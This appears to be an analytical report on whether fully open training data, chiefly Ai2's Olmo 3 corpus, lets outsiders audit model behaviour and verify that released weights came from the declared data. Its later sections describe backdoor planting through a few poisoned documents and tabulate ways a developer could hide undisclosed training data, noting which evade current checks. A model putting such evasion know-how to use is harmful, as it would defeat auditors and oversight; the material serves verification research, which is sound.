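# Open training data as an audit target: whether public pretraining corpora make model behaviour independently checkable

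## Training data, model openness and what an audit would check

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a passage, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of one) that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and repeats. The probabilities depend on billions of numbers called the model's weights. Developers set the weights by training the model on a very large body of text, called the training data or corpus. They run this text through the program and adjust the weights step by step to make the token that came next in the text more probable.

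Most developers do not publish their training data. A few do, most notably the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that releases the training text of its Olmo models along with their weights. How much this helps an outside auditor check a statement about a model's behaviour without taking the developer's word for it depends on the kind of statement and on several assumptions about the published data.

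### The stages of training

Ai2 released the Olmo 3 family of models, with 7 and 32 billion weights, in November 2025. The technical report *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes their training in unusual detail. The "Think" version, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, went through six training stages.

| Stage | Published dataset | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Dolma 3 Mix | 5.93 trillion tokens, from a pool of 9.31 trillion |
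| Midtraining | Dolma 3 Dolmino Mix | 100 billion tokens, from a pool of 2.19 trillion |
| Long-context extension | Dolma 3 Longmino Mix | 50 billion tokens (7B model) or 100 billion (32B), from a pool of 639 billion |
| Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) | Dolci Think SFT | about 2.27 million examples (7B) or 2.25 million (32B) |
| Preference training (DPO) | Dolci Think DPO | 200,000 pairs of answers |
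| Reinforcement learning | Dolci Think RL | 104,869 prompts |

Pretraining uses by far the most text of any training stage, and nearly all of it was written for some other purpose. Web pages make up 76.1% of the Dolma 3 Mix and academic PDFs another 13.6%. The rest is program code, mathematical web pages, scientific papers with their formulas intact, and Wikipedia and Wikibooks (0.04%). A list of sources and their shares of the total, like this one, is called a training-data mixture.

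The share of each source in the training mix is a design decision that reflects a judgement about which abilities to favour. Code from GitHub came to 137 billion tokens in the pool and 409 billion in the mix, because Ettinger and colleagues repeated it about three times on average, while web text shrank from 8.14 trillion tokens to 4.51 trillion. They sorted the web pages into 24 topics and 20 bands of quality, then favoured the better bands, with a cap of seven copies. To set the proportions, they trained many tiny models on different mixtures, fitted a regression to predict test performance from the shares, and searched for the mixture with the best predicted performance. On larger trial models, the chosen web mixture beat the natural proportions on average but did worse on 13 of 54 tasks.

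Midtraining comes next. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a study of methods for guessing whether a text was in a model's training data, defines it as a stage between pretraining and post-training in which the model trains on a smaller, higher-quality mixture while the weight adjustments get smaller. About a third of Olmo 3's midtraining mixture is still web pages and PDFs. The rest is code, mathematics, questions with answers, instructions and worked reasoning, much of it generated by other language models. The long-context stage then increases the amount of text the model can process at once from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens, using 34% long documents and 66% midtraining data.

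These three stages produce a base model, which continues text competently but is a poor assistant. Post-training turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates example answers to example prompts. About 90,000 of the 2.27 million examples for the 7B model (roughly 4%) come from datasets about safety. In preference training, the model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one marked preferred and the other rejected. For the Think models, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer from a strong model (Qwen 3 32B) and the rejected one from a much weaker model in the same family, so the label records which model wrote the answer rather than a judgement of that particular pair. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, and an automatic checker or another model scores them. The published dataset for this stage therefore contains the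 prompts and the means of scoring, but not the answers that changed the weights, which the model generated during training.

Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, during training, but a released model may not match any of them. For the 32B base model, the team ran midtraining twice on the same mixture with different random seeds and averaged the resulting weights. They then averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context stage.

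### Levels of openness

Outsiders can only send prompts to a closed model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and read its replies. GPT-4.1 also generated some of the reasoning in Olmo 3's midtraining data, so part of a corpus's origin can be hidden even when the corpus itself is public.

Anyone can download an open-weight model such as Qwen 3, Gemma 3 or Llama 3 and run it, inspect its internal activity or train it further, but the developer keeps the training data. Ai2 describes the work of Seo, who researches learning and complains that all other sufficiently good models "do not release anything about what data they were trained on". That claim is too strong unless "sufficiently good" excludes Stanford's Marin and the Swiss Apertus, which Ai2 itself counts as fully open.

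A fully open model comes with its weights, training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) lists all of these for OLMo 2, including thousands of checkpoints, as well as training logs.

The last category, the closed fine-tune, is a model that someone has trained further on undisclosed data, however open the original model was. If a company trains the Olmo 3 base model on its own customer-service transcripts, the published corpus still accounts for the base model but not for what the transcripts changed. That change may be large even though post-training sets are small compared with pretraining corpora.

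### Four kinds of claim

"This model refuses requests for dangerous instructions" is an existence claim, meaning a claim about what the model does. An auditor can test it, even on a closed model, by sending a set of such requests and counting the refusals. Comparing behaviour before and after a training stage also requires checkpoints, but not the training data. Ai2 (2026) describes one such comparison by Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. On a suite of refusal tests, Olmo complied with more harmful requests after preference training than before it, for instance when the request was placed inside a fictional story.

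Explanation claims go further by attributing the model's behaviour to certain data. Ai2's *Olmo and equivalent facts* (2025) provides a simple example. "Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raúl Maradona" states the same fact as the sentence with the two names swapped, yet models often assign a higher probability to one order. Anyone with access to a model's probabilities can confirm this. A team led by Yuan He at Oxford also found that the difference tracks the pretraining text, a result that required access to that text.

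A correlation between training data and a model's behaviour does not show that the data caused the behaviour. Xiao and Aranguri (2026), in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms*, tried to test causation for a harmful behaviour that they found in OLMo 2 after preference training. They compared the model's internal activity on test prompts with its activity on the preference pairs, ranked the pairs by similarity, and retrained the model on modified data to see whether the behaviour changed. An auditor with only the finished weights could have discovered the behaviour but not run that test.

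A novelty claim is a claim that a model solved a problem that was not in its training data. This matters for interpreting test scores because a model can score well by recalling answers. Ettinger and colleagues searched Olmo 3's candidate midtraining data for the tests they planned to use and found a lot of contamination, including some whole sets of test questions. They then trained once on the contaminated data and once on a cleaned version. Scores on several tests, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, were higher with the contamination. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that had leaked completely, the model did better with the cleaned data. The developers of Marin had seen the same thing and attributed it to a mismatch between the format of the leaked copies and that of the test. The lower scores on other tests after cleaning are also hard to interpret, since cleaning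 for DROP removed over 60,000 legitimate practice examples along with any test questions. Finding a test question in the corpus therefore refutes the novelty claim but doesn't show that the score was inflated.

Test material in a model's training data can go unnoticed for a long time when the corpus isn't available. Ettinger and colleagues cite reinforcement learning research on open-weight models in which spurious rewards raised scores as much as correct ones did. They name test material in the undisclosed midtraining data as a cause.

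Absence claims, which say that a model never trained on a certain kind of material, such as a novelist's books or private records, are the hardest to check. Ettinger and colleagues give bank statements as an example of what a language model should not train on, and they used two smaller models to flag PDFs with sensitive personal information and classify the type of document. The filter removed 4.9% of the PDFs that had passed the earlier steps. To find out whether it missed any bank statements, an auditor would need to examine the roughly 84 million PDFs in the final mix. Prompting the model cannot settle the question, because although reciting someone's account details would be good evidence of a leak, a model that never does so may still have trained on the statement.

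A single matching document can disprove a novelty or absence claim, even if only part of the corpus is available, but confirming the claim requires the whole corpus and a search that would have found any match. Explanation claims depend less on having the complete corpus, because an experiment can show that some known examples contributed to a behaviour even when other data is missing.

### Ai2's case for full openness

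Ai2 argues for publishing what it calls the model flow, meaning every stage, checkpoint, dataset and dependency used to create or modify a model. In *Olmo 3*, the post that launched the model family, Ai2 objects to treating models as snapshots because the final model alone lacks the context people need to adapt it. Much of this argument is about customisation. A researcher with the whole flow can go back to an earlier checkpoint, swap the midtraining data and continue training.

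In the same post, Ai2 also argues that, for the sake of accountability, models that shape the future should be "fully inspectable, not black boxes". It says that publishing the datasets lets anyone see exactly what data shaped a model's capabilities and reproduce Ai2's results. Its OlmoTrace tool, which matches a model's output against its training text, is meant to let users see "not only what the model is doing, but why". In November 2026 Ai2 added that independent researchers had used its releases to uncover unintended behaviours, gaps in medical knowledge, the origins of reasoning abilities and the reuse of human-written text, problems that it says would otherwise have stayed hidden.

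The Goodfire work best illustrates what Ai2 has in mind. According to Ai2, the researchers traced part of the rise in harmful compliance to pairs in Dolci where the preferred answer encouraged complying and the rejected one discouraged it. Leon Bergen, one of the researchers, says they did not have to guess which part of the pipeline was responsible, because they could change one component and compare the outcome with the official checkpoints. Ai2 has an obvious interest in publicising successful audits, and its blog is unlikely to report those that found nothing. However, the pairs are public, so others can inspect them.

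### The argument in five premises

"Anyone can see exactly what data shaped the model" packs several assertions into one. Spelled out, the argument that public data makes behaviour independently checkable has five premises:

1. The published record is complete. It covers everything the model trained on, at every stage.
2. The released weights came from that record, and from nothing else.
3. Outsiders can find the documents that bear on a given behaviour, and can understand them.
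4. Outsiders can establish what effect those documents had.
5. Someone else can repeat the result.

If all five premises hold, outsiders can check all four kinds of claim without trusting the developer. Existence claims need none of the premises about data. Novelty and absence claims depend on the first three, and need the fourth only if a match is found and someone wants to know whether it mattered. Explanation claims depend most on the second, third and fourth. The fifth lets a sceptic check the auditor too.

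Each premise, such as completeness, can fail while the others hold. Ettinger and colleagues say the mixes they released are reconstructions of the data sampled during the actual runs, and that these cover all the tokens used and list every document that contributed at least one token. That seems adequate for most purposes, but it is the developer's own statement about its records. Pretraining of the 32B model also stopped at 5.5 trillion tokens, about 7% short of the full mix, so a document can be in the published data without the model having been trained on it.

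Even a complete and accurate record of a corpus does not prove that a particular set of weights was trained on it. A developer could publish an honest corpus and then fine-tune the model on other data without disclosing it. There is no sign that Ai2 did this, but research on its corpus assumes that the published data produced the model. Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) describes an attempt to estimate which kinds of writing support a model's social reasoning, and acknowledges that such estimates hold only "if you can confirm the model actually trained on the documents in question".

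That study also gives reason to doubt the third premise. The team could not analyse the whole corpus, so they sampled about 5.68 million documents. Ai2 puts the total at 1.26 billion, while the technical report gives 3.87 billion for the pretraining mix and 9.97 billion for the pool. Even on the lowest figure, the sample is under half a per cent of the total. Auditors can search the whole corpus if they know the exact wording to look for, though Ettinger and colleagues' first attempt to remove the second version of SQuAD failed because of an error in preparing the text.

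An auditor who finds the relevant training data may still struggle to understand how it affects the model. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that post-training datasets contain incidental patterns, such as a link between a format and a kind of content, which developers often overlook and models learn. This can produce a model that rejects true facts when a question presents them in a particular format. Each document may look harmless, and someone reading them one at a time could easily miss a pattern that runs across the dataset.

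The leaked GSM8K problems were highly relevant and present in full but did not raise the score, so finding a relevant document in the corpus does not establish that it had a causal effect. The usual way to test for one is to change the suspect data and retrain. Goodfire did this for a harmful behaviour that emerges in preference training of OLMo 2 7B. Removing the examples that its method had flagged cut the behaviour by 63%, and swapping the preferred and rejected labels on them cut it by 78%. This is strong evidence that the flagged examples contributed, but over a third of the behaviour remained after the removal, and its cause has not been found.

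Finally, repeating a training run is expensive and does not reproduce the model exactly. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that the original 32B Think model took about 56 days on 1,024 high-end processors, or $2.75 million at market rates. Few auditors can afford that, so most will repeat one of the cheaper late stages and take the earlier ones as given. The two midtraining runs of the 32B model, which differed only in their random seeds, scored 66.8 and 65.4 on Ai2's group of mathematics tests, and the lower-scoring run did better on code. An auditor who repeats a run therefore has to decide how much of any difference is due to chance before drawing conclusions from it.

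## What fully open releases disclose and what they leave out

Disclosure means making information about a model's training available outside the organisation that trained it. Developers disclose training data at four levels of detail, and whether a published record is complete depends on the level an auditor needs.

At the lowest level of disclosure, a developer names a source, such as Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Outsiders then know roughly where the text came from, but not which pages the developer kept or how it cleaned them.

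A developer can go further and publish the recipe, meaning the steps that turn raw sources into the final corpus. *OLMo-Detect* summarises the recipe behind OLMo 2's web pages. The dataset's compilers applied rule-based filters to a raw crawl, removed duplicates, scored the remaining pages with a small text classifier and kept the top 10%. Someone with the same crawl and classifier could build a similar dataset, but couldn't tell from the recipe alone whether a particular page was kept.

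Publishing the training documents leaves open how often the model was trained on each one, and when. Ai2 trained the 7B version of OLMo 2 on 4 trillion tokens, or one pass through the pretraining mix. The 13B version got 1.2 passes and the 32B version 1.5, so some of the mix was repeated for the larger models, and a copy of the mix doesn't show which parts. This matters for memorisation because models are more likely to reproduce text that appears repeatedly in their training data.

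The fullest disclosure is the exact order of the training tokens. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, provided this for Pythia, a suite of models with 70 million to 12 billion weights. According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), every Pythia model trained on the same data in the same order, and EleutherAI released checkpoints from throughout training. An auditor can therefore list all the data a model had trained on by a given checkpoint, and all the data it trained on between that checkpoint and the next.

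To check a claim that something is absent from the training data, an auditor needs at least the documents themselves, because a recipe for building the corpus doesn't show whether its filters worked. The auditor also needs the order in which the documents were used in training to check claims about when a behaviour appeared and which data came just before it.

### An audit of 41 models

*What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, October 2026) compares what developers disclose about pretraining across 41 model entries from 17 families, where an entry is one release or a group of variants that share documentation. It uses 24 indicators from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford project that scores developers on how much they make public. Fifteen concern how developers acquired and processed the data and what it contains. The others cover computing resources, training methods, the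 models that a new model derives from, and overlap between training data and tests.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 extracted the evidence and proposed a score of 0 or 1 on each indicator. Both authors then checked every score against the developers' own documents. The second author reviewed the first author's records instead of scoring independently, so the study did not measure how often two independent coders would agree. An entry earned a point only if the documents met the whole requirement. An older report counted towards a newer model only if the newer documentation explicitly said the old description still applied.

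The 27 open-weight entries averaged 5.19 out of 24, and the 14 entries that Islam and Zaman class as open-source or reproducible averaged 16.07. The lowest open-source score was 14, and the highest open-weight score was 10.

| Requirement | Open-weight entries that met it (of 27) | Open-source entries that met it (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the training data | 23 | 14 |
| Methods of processing the data | 10 | 14 |
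| Five largest public datasets | 1 | 8 |
| Enough detail to rebuild the data | 0 | 14 |
| Training code | 0 | 14 |
| Shares of subject areas or types of site | 0 | 3 |
| Shares of languages | 2 | 0 |
| Computation used in the final run | 0 | 2 |
| A named outside party with access to the data | 0 | 0 |
| Overlap with every test reported | 0 | 0 |

The gap between the averages exaggerates the difference in documentation. Islam and Zaman acknowledge that they sorted entries into groups partly by whether code and data were available, then awarded points for the same things. Those two indicators account for 2 of the 10.9 points between the groups. Another 3.7 points come from four indicators about customer data and licensed data, where a developer that trains only on public text can easily earn credit by stating that it used neither.

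Some of the zeros are also misleading. No entry got credit for giving an outside party access to its data, because the indicator requires the developer to name at least one independent party with access. Yet anyone can download Olmo 3's corpus. Similarly, none of the open-source entries reported language shares that met the requirement, but an outsider could calculate them by running a language detector over a public corpus.

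The zero for test overlap should be read in a similar way. To earn the point, a developer must report the overlap for every capability test whose results it publishes. Meta described its method for finding overlaps in Llama 3.1's training data and gave results for the main tests, but it left some out and so scored zero. Ettinger and colleagues' contamination work on Olmo 3 did not earn the point either, but outsiders can search Olmo 3's corpus for the missing tests, which they can't do for Llama 3.1.

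A high score doesn't guarantee that the documents are still available. To earn the point for giving enough detail to rebuild the data, a developer must list the public and third-party data and where to get them, and these lists can go out of date. Cerebras-GPT scored highest in the whole audit, with 18. Its developer trained it on the Pile, a public corpus that included nearly 200,000 pirated books. In 2023 the site that hosted the books took them down after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. The full description of the corpus is still available, but an auditor can no longer get all of the documents from the original host.

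Islam and Zaman also left out post-training, so their scores don't cover the preference pairs that Goodfire examined. A release could score well even if its fine-tuning data were secret.

### Records that get worse

Developers don't reliably disclose more over time. Islam and Zaman compared 24 models, each with the next one in its family. The disclosure score fell in 11 cases, rose in 6 and stayed the same in 7.

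Llama is the clearest case. For Llama 1, Meta listed seven named sources with their shares, from Common Crawl at 67% down to the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange at 2%. For Llama 2, it said only that the data was a new mix of publicly available sources. The Llama 3.1 report again left out the named sources but gave four broad categories: 50% general knowledge, 25% mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% multilingual text. It also explained the processing in more detail than the Llama 2 report, so the total score rose from 6 to 8, still below the 10 for Llama 1.

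OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 both scored 17, but six items changed between them. Olmo 3 gained credit for its account of web crawling, the shares of subject areas in its data and its training hardware. It lost credit for the amount of computation, the provider of the computers and the models it depends on. It lost those points because its documents, and any older ones they explicitly rely on, didn't meet the requirements, which doesn't show that Ai2 withdrew anything or changed its practice. The shares of subject areas are probably more useful to an auditor studying behaviour than the name of a computing provider, so I would not read the equal totals as a sign that nothing improved.

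A report written at release can also leave out decisions that shaped the corpus. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes that developers keep a running log that makes later alterations detectable. For pretraining, the log would record where each part of the corpus came from, its licence, the filtering rules, the versions of the dataset that entered training, and who approved any exceptions. The paper uses OLMo as an example of a model whose developers already document much of this in prose. Such a log would help an auditor notice if a developer had changed earlier entries, but it would not reveal a dataset that the developer never recorded.

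### Closed models behind open corpora

Some of the text in Olmo 3's public corpus comes from models whose training data is secret. Wolfe's *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance* quotes the technical report's claim to release every "dependency" used to build the model. If the dependencies include the models that helped make the data, Ai2 can't release them all, because it doesn't have the training data of OpenAI's or Alibaba's models.

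In *Open and Shut*, a post in his newsletter argmin, Berkeley computer scientist Benjamin Recht calls Olmo a laudable example of a model with an open corpus, then lists the closed models used to make its training data. FineMath, a collection of mathematical web pages in the pretraining data, relies on annotations by Meta's Llama. Qwen generated some of the mathematics for later stages, and a GPT-4 model generated some of the worked reasoning. Recht thinks FineMath still counts as open because anyone can download it. He is less sure about text written by closed models, and asks whether using it ends the attempt at full openness.

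One of his readers answered that an open corpus shouldn't contain any such text. If Wikipedia and the out-of-copyright books of Project Gutenberg aren't enough to make a decent question-answering system, the reader argued, researchers should treat that as a technical problem to solve. Excluding the text would give a cleaner record, but the model available to audit would probably be much weaker, and so even less like the models people use.

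The opposite view is that the text's origin doesn't matter because outsiders can read the text itself. How well this works depends on what the closed model did.

Olmo 3 trained on GPT-4.1's answers but not on GPT-4.1's own corpus, so the published answers are the complete record of what reached Olmo 3 from that source. An auditor can test whether those answers caused a behaviour, but can't find out why GPT-4.1 wrote them that way. Model-written text can also carry traits of the model that produced it, which a reader would not notice. Claims that a test question was new to Olmo 3 are even harder to check, because GPT-4.1 may have seen the question in its own training and reproduced it in other words. A search of Olmo 3's corpus for the original wording would miss it.

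Filtering is harder to check, because the final corpus contains only the documents that the filter kept. Islam and Zaman cite research which found that the filters for C4, a public web corpus, had disproportionately removed text associated with minority identities. To detect this, an auditor needs the rejected pages, or at least the raw source and a working copy of the filter. If the filter relies on a language model to annotate documents, an open-weight model such as Llama is easier to audit than a closed one, because the auditor can keep a copy and repeat the annotation, whereas a closed model's owner can change it or switch it off.

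Closed models also grade answers, as one did for OLMo 2's preference pairs. The published data includes both the answers and the grades, so an auditor can look for a systematic preference, such as higher marks for longer answers, without knowing how the grader acquired it.

### Who publishes training data

The audit's open-source group gives a fair picture of the field, although Islam and Zaman chose the entries and did not attempt a full inventory. Several of the models, including BLOOM, GPT-NeoX, Pythia and Cerebras-GPT, date from 2023 or earlier. They are still useful for studying how models learn, but they are far behind current models.

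Among the more recent releases, Apertus scored 15 and both Marin models scored 16. Apertus identified its largest public datasets but did not meet the requirement on training hardware. Marin met the hardware requirement but did not identify its largest public datasets. Its developers also published detailed retrospectives instead of conventional technical reports, which Islam and Zaman accepted as equivalent. K2, from the LLM360 project, scored 17. Its successor, K2 V2, scored 15 because it lost the points for hardware and computing provider. The two K2 models and Olmo 3 were the only ones in the audit that adequately reported the shares of subject areas in their training data. Nvidia, which was not in the sample, publishes part of the training data for its Nemotron models.

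Because this group has so few developers, it matters whether Ai2 will keep going. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, left in March 2026. GeekWire later reported that at least ten former Ai2 staff, including the core of the OLMo group, had joined Microsoft's Superintelligence team. Bill Hilf, Ai2's board chair, had said that "extreme-scale open model research" was extraordinarily expensive and very hard to do inside a non-profit. Ai2's main funder had also moved from an annual budget to funding individual proposals. According to The Decoder, observers expected the funder to favour applications over open foundation models.

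Ai2's own statements suggest otherwise. In an interview Ai2 published on 1 May, interim chief executive Peter Clark said open models "remain fundamental to what we do". A week later, Ai2's *Open by design* (2026) announced that a new computing cluster was running, as part of a $152 million project with the US National Science Foundation and Nvidia. Iz Beltagy, who had returned to lead research on the Olmo team, listed "scaled pretraining" among its plans.

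The releases are better evidence than the statements. In March, Ai2 (2026) released the weights, intermediate checkpoints and training code for Olmo Hybrid, which uses a different internal architecture. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* followed on 30 November with five base models of between 275 million and 2.7 billion weights. Ai2 published their training data and code along with 1,707 intermediate checkpoints. It presents the models as a modern replacement for Pythia, whose largest model scores around chance on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test.

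Olmicro was the first of four releases Ai2 planned for that week. The other three were for research agents, web navigation and multimodal AI, so none directly succeeded the 32B Olmo 3. Ai2 has clearly not abandoned open data, but it is uncertain whether it will again publish the data for a general-purpose language model of that size or larger. The plan for scaled pretraining is the best sign that it intends to.

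### What definitions and laws require

No major rule requires developers to publish their training documents. The closest is the 2024 Open Source AI Definition from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition of open-source software. To qualify, a developer must release the weights and code, and describe the training data in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The developer must also list all the training data that is publicly available or obtainable from third parties, and say where to get it. It may withhold data it can't legally share, as long as it describes that data. A model can therefore meet this definition without being fully open in the sense used here.

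The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they trained on. In the European Commission's template, developers name the main public datasets, describe private ones in general terms, and list the most heavily scraped web domains. The requirement also applies to open-source models, which are exempt from some of the Act's other documentation duties.

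California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. The summary covers the datasets' sources or owners and approximate size, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer used synthetic data.

Both laws require little more than naming data sources, which is of some use to an auditor. A novelist who finds a pirate library among a model's listed domains has good reason to doubt a promise that the model never trained on her books. But it proves little if her publisher isn't listed, because the books could have come from a smaller site or from within a larger dataset. The summaries required by these laws can't be used to trace a behaviour to particular training examples.

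### Reasons for keeping data private

Copyright is the most obvious obstacle to publishing training data. In argmin's *Public Intelligence*, Recht calls data the hard part of building open models, harder than finding people or computing power. Lawsuits have revealed that companies trained on pirated libraries of books and papers. The companies argue that training is fair use because it transforms the work. That argument doesn't obviously extend to posting the books online for anyone to download, so a developer that believes its training was legal can still have good reason not to publish the corpus.

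Recht proposes changing the law so that developers of open models can use the same material as the closed companies. Until then, developers can train only on text they are allowed to share, or publish links to the rest. One commenter on his post objects that it is a kind of trickery for developers to claim they merely point to data that they have clearly downloaded and processed. For auditors, the larger drawback is that linked pages change and disappear.

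Publishing a corpus can also harm people whose details are in it. A phone number on an obscure web page becomes easier to find once it is in a searchable dataset, and deleting it later won't remove it from copies others have made. Withholding the corpus only partly solves this. Islam and Zaman cite work in which researchers recovered training examples, some with personal information, from a model's outputs. People also can't find out that a developer used their data if the corpus is secret.

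In 2023 a researcher at Stanford found links to child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset for training image models, and its publisher took it offline. Publishing the dataset had arguably helped to distribute the links, but it also allowed the researcher to find them. A private dataset with the same content might never have been checked in this way. The case most strongly supports screening a corpus thoroughly before releasing it.

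Withholding data for competitive reasons, by contrast, protects only the developer. Working out a good training mixture is expensive, and Ai2 estimates that in some cases exploratory work takes 82% of the effort in a training project. A company that publishes its data and recipe gives much of that work to its rivals. Ai2 uses the same figure to argue for openness, because other laboratories then don't have to repeat the experiments, but a commercial developer has little incentive to save them the effort.

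Most of these objections are to publishing the data, and don't rule out letting an independent auditor inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. This would protect personal details and trade secrets far better than a public download. But only auditors approved by the developer could do the work, and outsiders would have to trust their findings without being able to reproduce them.

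## Verifying that the published data produced the released weights

Weight provenance concerns whether a model's released weights came only from the data and recipe the developer declared. The corpus and the weights are separate files, and nothing in either shows that the corpus produced the weights.

Outsiders can test whether a model predicts the published documents unusually well. If it does, the developer probably trained on them, because models tend to predict text they trained on better than similar text they didn't. But the test can't show whether the developer also trained on documents left out of the release, because a model trained on extra text would still predict the published documents well. Even a small omission can matter, since a few poisoned documents can be enough to plant a backdoor, meaning a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

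An auditor who can afford to train the model again on the published data will almost certainly get weights that don't match the released ones, even if the published data is the data that was used, because rounding differs slightly between training runs.

### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Computers do most of the arithmetic in training with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits. After each operation, the computer rounds the result to the nearest number it can store, so a sum can depend on the order of addition. Suppose it can store three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts from the left, 100 + 0.4 makes 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the other 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 makes 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

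Real hardware stores more digits than this and makes much smaller errors, but training involves a huge number of long sums. Processors speed these up by splitting each sum into parts and adding the parts in parallel, and different processors split them differently. They also differ in how often they round. For 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02, a three-digit computer that rounds after the multiplication gets 1.02 − 1.02, or 0. Some processors do both operations in one step and round only at the end, which gives 0.0001.

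These discrepancies accumulate because each training step, which adjusts the weights once using a batch of text, starts from weights that carry the rounding errors of all earlier steps. vLLM's *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* shows that such errors can matter in practice. In reinforcement learning, one program often generates the model's answers while another uses them to adjust the weights. When the two programs used different low-level routines to fine-tune a small Qwen 3 model, the model earned less reward over 100 steps than when their arithmetic matched exactly.

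An auditor who reruns the training and gets different weights can't tell whether the cause was hardware rounding differences or undisclosed data. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) makes this point and proposes that the developer give the auditor extra information about the run so that the auditor can remove the hardware's effect.

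Most training software has a deterministic mode, but a run that repeats exactly on one kind of processor can still give a different result on another. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes determinism, which means getting the same result every time on the same machine, from bitwise reproducibility, which means getting exactly the same result on different hardware. Changing the number of processors also affects the result, because ordinary training software then distributes the data in a different order. An auditor relying on determinism to check Olmo 3 might therefore need to match a cluster of 1,024 processors.

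### Proof-of-learning

A verifier can accept small differences instead of requiring an exact match. *Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed keeping a log of the training run so that someone else can repeat parts of it and check that the results are close enough. The method was intended for settling disputes about who trained a stolen model and for checking the work of outside contractors who do some of the training.

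1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings and which examples went into each step. The log also includes a hash of those examples, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
2. The developer encrypts the log for the verifier, signs it and publishes it with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. If the developer claims to have drawn them at random, a statistical test shows whether they fit the declared distribution. If they came from an existing model, that model needs its own proof.
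4. The verifier measures how far the weights moved between consecutive checkpoints and selects the largest moves from each pass through the data.
5. For each selected move, the verifier loads the earlier checkpoint, retrains on the recorded examples and measures the distance between the result and the later checkpoint. The move passes if the distance is no greater than a tolerance, δ.

The verifier checks the largest weight changes between checkpoints because honest training tends to change the weights gradually, while a log forged by joining unrelated checkpoints is likely to contain a big jump.

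*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) defines a valid log more strictly, requiring every recorded step to reproduce the next set of weights to within the tolerance δ. Jia and colleagues' verifier tests only a sample of steps, to save money. Undisclosed data could go unnoticed if it affected steps the verifier skipped, or if it moved the weights by less than δ. Lowering δ catches smaller changes but risks rejecting honest developers whose hardware rounds differently.

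The method also assumes that a forger wants to avoid the cost of training. A developer that wants to hide how it trained a model has already paid for the training and may be willing to pay more to disguise it. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) found that the checks were not robust even against forgers who spend less than training would cost, and concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better understanding of deep learning.

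Verification is harder for models trained in several stages, because each stage needs its own proof and the probabilities of passing multiply. If an honest log had a 95% chance of passing at each stage, a six-stage model like Olmo 3 Think would pass all of them only 74% of the time. Because every stage needs a proof, a company that fine-tunes an open model can't prove where its weights came from unless the original developer also kept a log.

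### Proof-of-training-data

In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) address the case of a developer who trains on one dataset and declares another. They define a proof-of-training-data as a procedure in which the verifier, with high probability, accepts a true account of the training and rejects any false one, whatever the developer does within the limits of feasible computation. Cryptography could in principle provide such a proof, but they consider it too slow to be practical for training. They instead offer a set of checks that need less computation, and acknowledge that these don't meet their definition.

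The verifier works from a training transcript containing the data, code, settings and intermediate checkpoints. Choi and colleagues assume that a developer will show this transcript only to a verifier it trusts to keep it secret. A fully open release already includes most of the transcript, so anyone with enough computing power could check the weights. This is probably the main thing public data adds to verifying weights.

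Before training, the developer hashes every document, combines the hashes with a number of its choice and hashes the result. This produces a seed, which a public random number generator turns into the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing one character in one document gives a completely different seed, and so a different order. If the developer later presented a cleaned-up corpus as the original, its order wouldn't fit the checkpoints. Developers can't add this protection after training, so it can't be used to check older models whose developers didn't derive the seed this way.

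The verifier then tests whether each checkpoint reflects the data that supposedly came just before it. The test uses the model's loss, a penalty that is higher when the model gives the actual next token a lower probability. Choi and colleagues measure how well a model has memorised a document as

memorisation = average loss on held-out text − loss on the document

The researchers trained a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights on 8.8 billion tokens and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. On average, the model's memorisation of each segment of data peaked at the first checkpoint after it trained on that segment, then faded. They found the same pattern in Pythia models of up to a billion weights, which they could test because EleutherAI had published the exact order of the data. The effect was stronger in larger models but weaker near the end of training. Data added late in training may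 therefore be harder to examine, which is unfortunate because the end of a run is a natural place to add it.

Choi and colleagues simulated several kinds of deception on GPT-2.

| What the developer does | What gives it away |
|---|---|
| Skips some of the declared data | Weaker memorisation of that segment than expected |
| Joins two separate training runs | A jump in the weights, and no memorisation of data from before the join |
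| Invents checkpoints by blending two real ones | No peak in memorisation after each segment |
| Adds a lot of undisclosed data to a segment | A larger change in the weights than usual, and a mismatch when the verifier retrains the segment |
| Adds a modest amount to a few segments | Nothing reliable |

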